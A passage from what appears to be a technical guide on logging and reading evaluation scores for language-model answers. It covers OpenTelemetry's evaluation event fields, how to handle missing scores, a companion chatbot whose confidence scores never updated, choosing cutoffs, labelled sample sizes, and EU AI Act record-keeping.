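The closest thing to a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines shared names for the data that software records about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* describes the event "gen_ai.evaluation.result", which stores one score for one answer.

| Field | Required? | Possible value for the boiler answer |
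|---|---|---|
| Name of the metric | Always | Faithfulness |
| Score value | If applicable | 0.88 |
| Score label | If applicable | pass |
| Explanation | Recommended | 7 of 8 words occur in the passage |
| ID of the answer | Recommended when available | answer-0417 |
| Error type | If the evaluation failed | – |

Only the name is always required, so the boiler tool could meet the specification by storing "Faithfulness" and 0.88. *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of fields for generative AI, warns that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, and asks implementers to document their labels. But the event has no field for the scoring method, the range of the scale, the judge's model and prompt, or any test of the score's accuracy. A developer could put some of this in the explanation, but nobody can reliably search or filter free text.

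Other fields on the same list cover the model, the name of the prompt and the retrieved documents. In the boiler record, these would describe the call that produced the answer, while the score may come from a different model with a different prompt. The field for retrieved documents should hold at least an ID and a relevance score for each document. The relevance score is another number between 0 and 1 beside the answer, and a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of support. The ID doesn't preserve the retrieved passage if someone later edits the manual.

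The specification is still unfinished. The project now maintains it in a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026. As of 21 August, the new repository was marked "Development" and had no official release. Field names may still change, so a company that uses them should also record which version it followed. Wang adds that OpenTelemetry records an evaluator's result without doing the evaluation, so a standard field name is not evidence that the score is valid.

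### A fuller record

The next table fills the gaps for two of the boiler scores, with invented details.

| Field | Faithfulness score | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Source faithfulness | Correctness |
| Method and version | Token overlap precision, version 2, exact matches only | Stated confidence, version 3 |
| Scored by | A program | The model that wrote the answer |
| Exact prompt | None | Full text, stored under an ID |
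| Model version | None | Exact version that replied |
| Timing | After the answer | After the answer, in the same conversation |
| Scale | 0 to 1, higher means more shared words | 0 to 1, higher means more likely to be correct |
| Source passages | Model K manual, revision 4, passage 12 | The same passage |
| Raw value | 0.875 | 0.92 |
| Recalibrated value | None | 0.70, from map 5 |
| Validation study | None | 400 labelled answers from June 2026 |

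The target and the method need separate fields because readers have to judge whether the method measures the target well. For a risk rating, such as the one OpenHands stores, the target field should also specify the harm, who might suffer it and over what period.

The record has to include the full text of the prompt because small changes in wording can change a model's stated confidence. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model a developer requests, such as "gpt-4", and the model that replies, such as "gpt-4-0613". The second field matters more here because a vendor can replace the model behind a general name without any change in the developer's code.

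The timing of the request for a score matters because models rate an action or answer differently when they have just produced it. Recording that the request came "after the answer" isn't specific enough, since a request in a new conversation can give a different result from one in the same conversation.

The raw value should stay in the record after recalibration, because nobody can apply a better calibration map later without it. Readers also need to know whether a cutoff applies to the raw or the calibrated value. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Qian and colleagues, 2026) kept both scores in a simulation of a system that flags groups of search queries for review. With the cutoff at 0.50, the system flagged 119 of 400 groups using the raw scores and 105 using the calibrated ones.

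The last row records a validation study, or "None" if there isn't one. A reader who sees that nobody has validated the 0.88 can treat it as a word count.

This information takes little space because most of it is the same for thousands of answers. A developer can store the shared part once as a numbered scoring configuration, then record only that number, the scores and the passage versions with each answer. Questions and answers take more room and often contain personal data, which is why OpenTelemetry makes recording them optional. But without the text, nobody can label an answer or recompute its score. One compromise is to keep the full text of a random sample under restricted access and delete it after labelling.

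### Names and missing values

A word-overlap score should have a name such as "token overlap precision", which describes the calculation and stays accurate whatever later tests find. "Faithfulness" is a claim about what the calculation measures, and that claim can be badly wrong, as when the refund answer with the missing "not" scored 1.0. Customers may find "faithfulness" easier to understand, and it can still appear in the target field. But it shouldn't be the name on a dashboard, where nobody sees the other fields.

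A missing score must not be recorded as zero, because zero is a possible result. On a faithfulness scale, zero means the source supports nothing in the answer, and on many risk scales it means there is no danger. Code that replaces missing scores with zeros can therefore make a well-supported answer look unsupported or a dangerous action look safe.

The score that Zhou and colleagues used shows the second case. It doesn't rate answers. It rates how much a retrieved web page needs review because its publisher may have an interest in the question, as with a vendor's comparison of its own product with a rival's. Reviewers rate the publisher's interest *I*, how far the page advocates one side *A*, how poorly it discloses the interest *O*, and how independent it appears *P*, each from 0 to 1. The page's score is

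$$S = (I \cdot A \cdot O \cdot P)^{1/4}$$

If a page gets 0.75 on three ratings and the fourth is missing, storing the missing rating as zero makes *S* zero, which gives the page the lowest priority for review. Of the 200 pages in the study, 14 had no score because the page was unavailable, incomplete or the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues recorded those scores as missing and specified that such pages go to a reviewer.

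Leaving missing scores out of an average can mislead too. Suppose a claim check times out on ten of 100 answers, and the other 90 have an average score of 0.90. Counting the missing scores as zeros gives an average of 0.81. Leaving them out gives 0.90, which is right only if the ten answers resemble the rest. They may not, because long answers may be more likely both to time out and to contain an unsupported claim. The true average could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.91, so a report should give the number of missing scores beside the average.

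In OpenTelemetry's format, a failed evaluation can have an error type and no score. Developers should also distinguish a failed evaluation from one that doesn't apply. If a model answers a question about a boiler with "I don't know", it makes no claims about the boiler, so the share of its claims that the source supports is undefined (zero divided by zero).

### Checking that the score ever changes

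A stored score can also be a default that the software never updates. Ikeda and Ishikawa of the Japanese company Mamezo found this in Lita, a companion chatbot they had built and run for about a month with nine colleagues (*Where the Evidence Lives*, September 2026).

Lita stored notes about itself and observations about its users' habits. Each entry started with a confidence of 0.3. When a new entry matched an old one, the software was supposed to raise the old entry's confidence by 0.1 instead of storing a duplicate. When a new entry contradicted an old one, it was supposed to lower the old entry's confidence by 0.15.

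Ikeda and Ishikawa compared this design with the program's code and its logs of every entry Lita stored. Confidence stayed at 0.3 across all 586 writes. The matching test split each entry at its spaces and required at least three shared words, but the entries were in Japanese and contained no spaces. The program therefore treated each entry as a single word, so no two entries could match.

The error affected which observations about users Lita kept. When a store was full, the software deleted the entry with the lowest confidence. Since every entry had the same confidence, it deleted the oldest one. Lita kept 106 of 402 observations, including 12 of 61 about the most talkative participant and 10 of 15 about the least talkative.

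Lita's confidence score was a count of repeated observations, so the case isn't evidence about how well models judge their own answers. But it shows that any test of validity should first check whether the mechanism behind the score ran at all. A constant score doesn't prove that the mechanism failed, because the small models in Cacioli's tests did write nearly constant confidence scores. A developer needs the code and the logs to tell a field that never updates from a model that always writes 95.

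A few routine checks would have caught the fault in Lita. A developer can count the distinct values in each field and the records that still hold the default, and confirm that the value changes after an event that should change it. The developer can also send the system a known bad case every week, such as the refund answer with the missing "not", and raise an alarm if a claim check accepts it. A history of changes is more useful than a list of current scores. Lita's users could list what it stored about them at any time, but not what it had discarded.

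### Rules for reading

**Scores with different targets are better kept separate than averaged**, because an average can hide what went wrong. For example, one answer about a boiler might be false but fully supported by an outdated manual, while another is true but contradicted by that manual. If both scores are accurate, the first answer gets 0 for correctness and 1 for faithfulness, the second gets 1 and 0, and both average 0.5. The first answer shows that the search index needs a new manual. The second shows that the model isn't following its documents, which may need a different prompt. Averaging is less of a problem when both scores have the same target, as when Meyer and colleagues combined stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers.

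An average can hide large differences between the items it combines. Ikeda and Ishikawa asked nine of Lita's users whether seven statements described Lita. Agreement was 72% for the four statements about its style, such as its sensitivity to sound, but 22% for the three about its relations with people. The combined figure would be about 51%.

**Set cutoffs on labelled local data.** A cutoff of 0.8 from another company's system, or from a vendor's manual, may correspond to a very different accuracy on a developer's own questions. The right cutoff also depends on costs. Let *p* be the measured accuracy of answers in a score band, *C* the cost of reviewing one answer and *L* the loss from a wrong answer that nobody catches. If reviewers find every error, reviewing the band pays when

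$$(1-p)\,L > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{C}{L}$$

If reviewing an answer costs $2 and a wrong answer loses $40, reviewers should check any confidence band where accuracy is below 95%. That includes answers with a stored confidence of 0.95 if only 70% of them are right. The developer should test the chosen cutoff on labelled answers not used to choose it, since the cutoff that looks best on one sample will usually do somewhat worse on the next.

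Small changes in the cutoff can also change the workload a lot. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, a cutoff of 0.40 flagged 163 of the 400 query groups, while a cutoff of 0.60 flagged 67. The data were synthetic, so the counts would differ in another system.

**Developers should recheck scores after any change of model or prompt.** Ikeda and Ishikawa tried three wordings of a prompt asking a model judge, GPT-4o, whether one of Lita's notes made another redundant. On the 15 most similar pairs of notes, the judge called 100% redundant with the first wording, 6.7% with the second and 40% with the third. On 398 pairs, it called 5.8% redundant with the third wording in Japanese and 0.3% with an English translation of it. A developer who translated a judge's prompt without rechecking could mistake such a drop for a change in the system being judged.

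Two members of the research team also labelled 100 pairs using the third wording, and their agreement was no better than chance (kappa 0.02). Recording the prompt can't resolve this disagreement, because the two labellers didn't agree on what the question meant.

How much work a recheck takes depends on what changed. If only the scoring prompt or the judge has changed, the developer can rescore old answers and compare the results with the labels they already have. If the model that writes the answers has changed, people have to label a fresh sample of its answers.

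**Reviewers should label a random sample as well as the flagged answers.** Suppose a system writes 10,000 answers and flags the 1,000 with the lowest confidence. Reviewers check all of those and find 400 errors. The other 9,000 are 95% accurate, so they contain 450 errors, more than half of the total. A company that checks only flagged answers won't find those 450 errors or be able to measure how many its flag misses.

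Now suppose reviewers also check 200 random answers from the 9,000 and find ten errors, or 5%. The estimate for the whole system has to weight each group by its size:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000}\times 0.40 + \frac{9{,}000}{10{,}000}\times 0.05 = 8.5\%$$

Pooling the 1,200 checked answers would give 410 errors, an error rate of 34%. That is four times too high, because reviewers checked a far larger share of the answers likely to be wrong. The sample of 200 is also small. It contained ten errors, so the true number of errors among the unflagged answers could easily be anywhere from about 250 to 800.

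### How many answers to label

For a random sample of independent answers, the number needed to estimate an accuracy *p* to within a margin *d* is approximately

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate an accuracy near 90% to within three percentage points,

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 384.2$$

which rounds up to 385.

| Expected accuracy | Margin | Labelled answers needed |
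|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 points | 139 |
| 90% | 3 points | 385 |
| 90% | 1 point | 3,458 |
| 70% | 3 points | 897 |

These numbers apply to one score band, such as all answers with confidence between 0.9 and 1. A developer who wants the same precision in five bands, each about 90% accurate, needs about 1,925 labelled answers. Bands with lower accuracy need more. If the developer labels 385 answers in total and 231 of them fall in the top band, the margin of error for that band is nearly four percentage points.

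Small systems can use fewer labels. If a band contains only 500 answers and the aim is to describe just those, 218 labels are enough for a margin of three points. The formula doesn't account for similarity between answers, and 385 answers to variations on 20 questions contain much less information than 385 answers to unrelated questions. It also doesn't account for labeling mistakes, which affected more than 3% of cases in some of the benchmarks examined earlier.

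### Effects on the people who see the scores

Showing users a score can also change what they do. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model that wasn't a language model. When people saw the model's confidence, they followed its predictions more often where the confidence was high, but their final predictions didn't become more accurate. This may be because people had too little knowledge that wasn't already reflected in the model's predictions, so they couldn't correct its mistakes.

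*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit from expressing uncertainty. In the experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An impersonal phrase, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

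If people rely more on answers with high scores, an overconfident model will lead them to accept more errors. Scores are therefore only worth displaying after a test shows that answers with higher scores are more accurate. If a model gives nearly every answer a score of 95, it would be better to show no number.

Users' satisfaction can't replace that test. Lita's users rated its understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale, although it had discarded 74% of its observations about them and never updated its confidence in the rest. The survey was small and anonymous, so Ikeda and Ishikawa couldn't compare any person's rating with what Lita had kept about that person. But users see only what a system recalls or forgets in conversation, so they can't tell whether a stored number ever changed.

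### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organization that uses the system.

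These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Providers must then keep the logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

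Many document assistants will fall outside these rules. Under the amending regulation, software intended solely to assist users doesn't count as a safety component, so a tool that only answers questions about boiler manuals probably wouldn't be high-risk on that ground. An agent that controls a boiler's pressure sensor could be high-risk.

Article 12 doesn't call for confidence, faithfulness or risk scores. It lists required log contents only for certain biometric systems, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* summarizes as the time of use, the database checked, the data that matched and the people who verified the result. For other systems, aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A provider could still need scores to meet the general record-keeping duty. If a confidence cutoff decides which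 answers a person reviews, the score and the cutoff help explain why a harmful answer went out without review.
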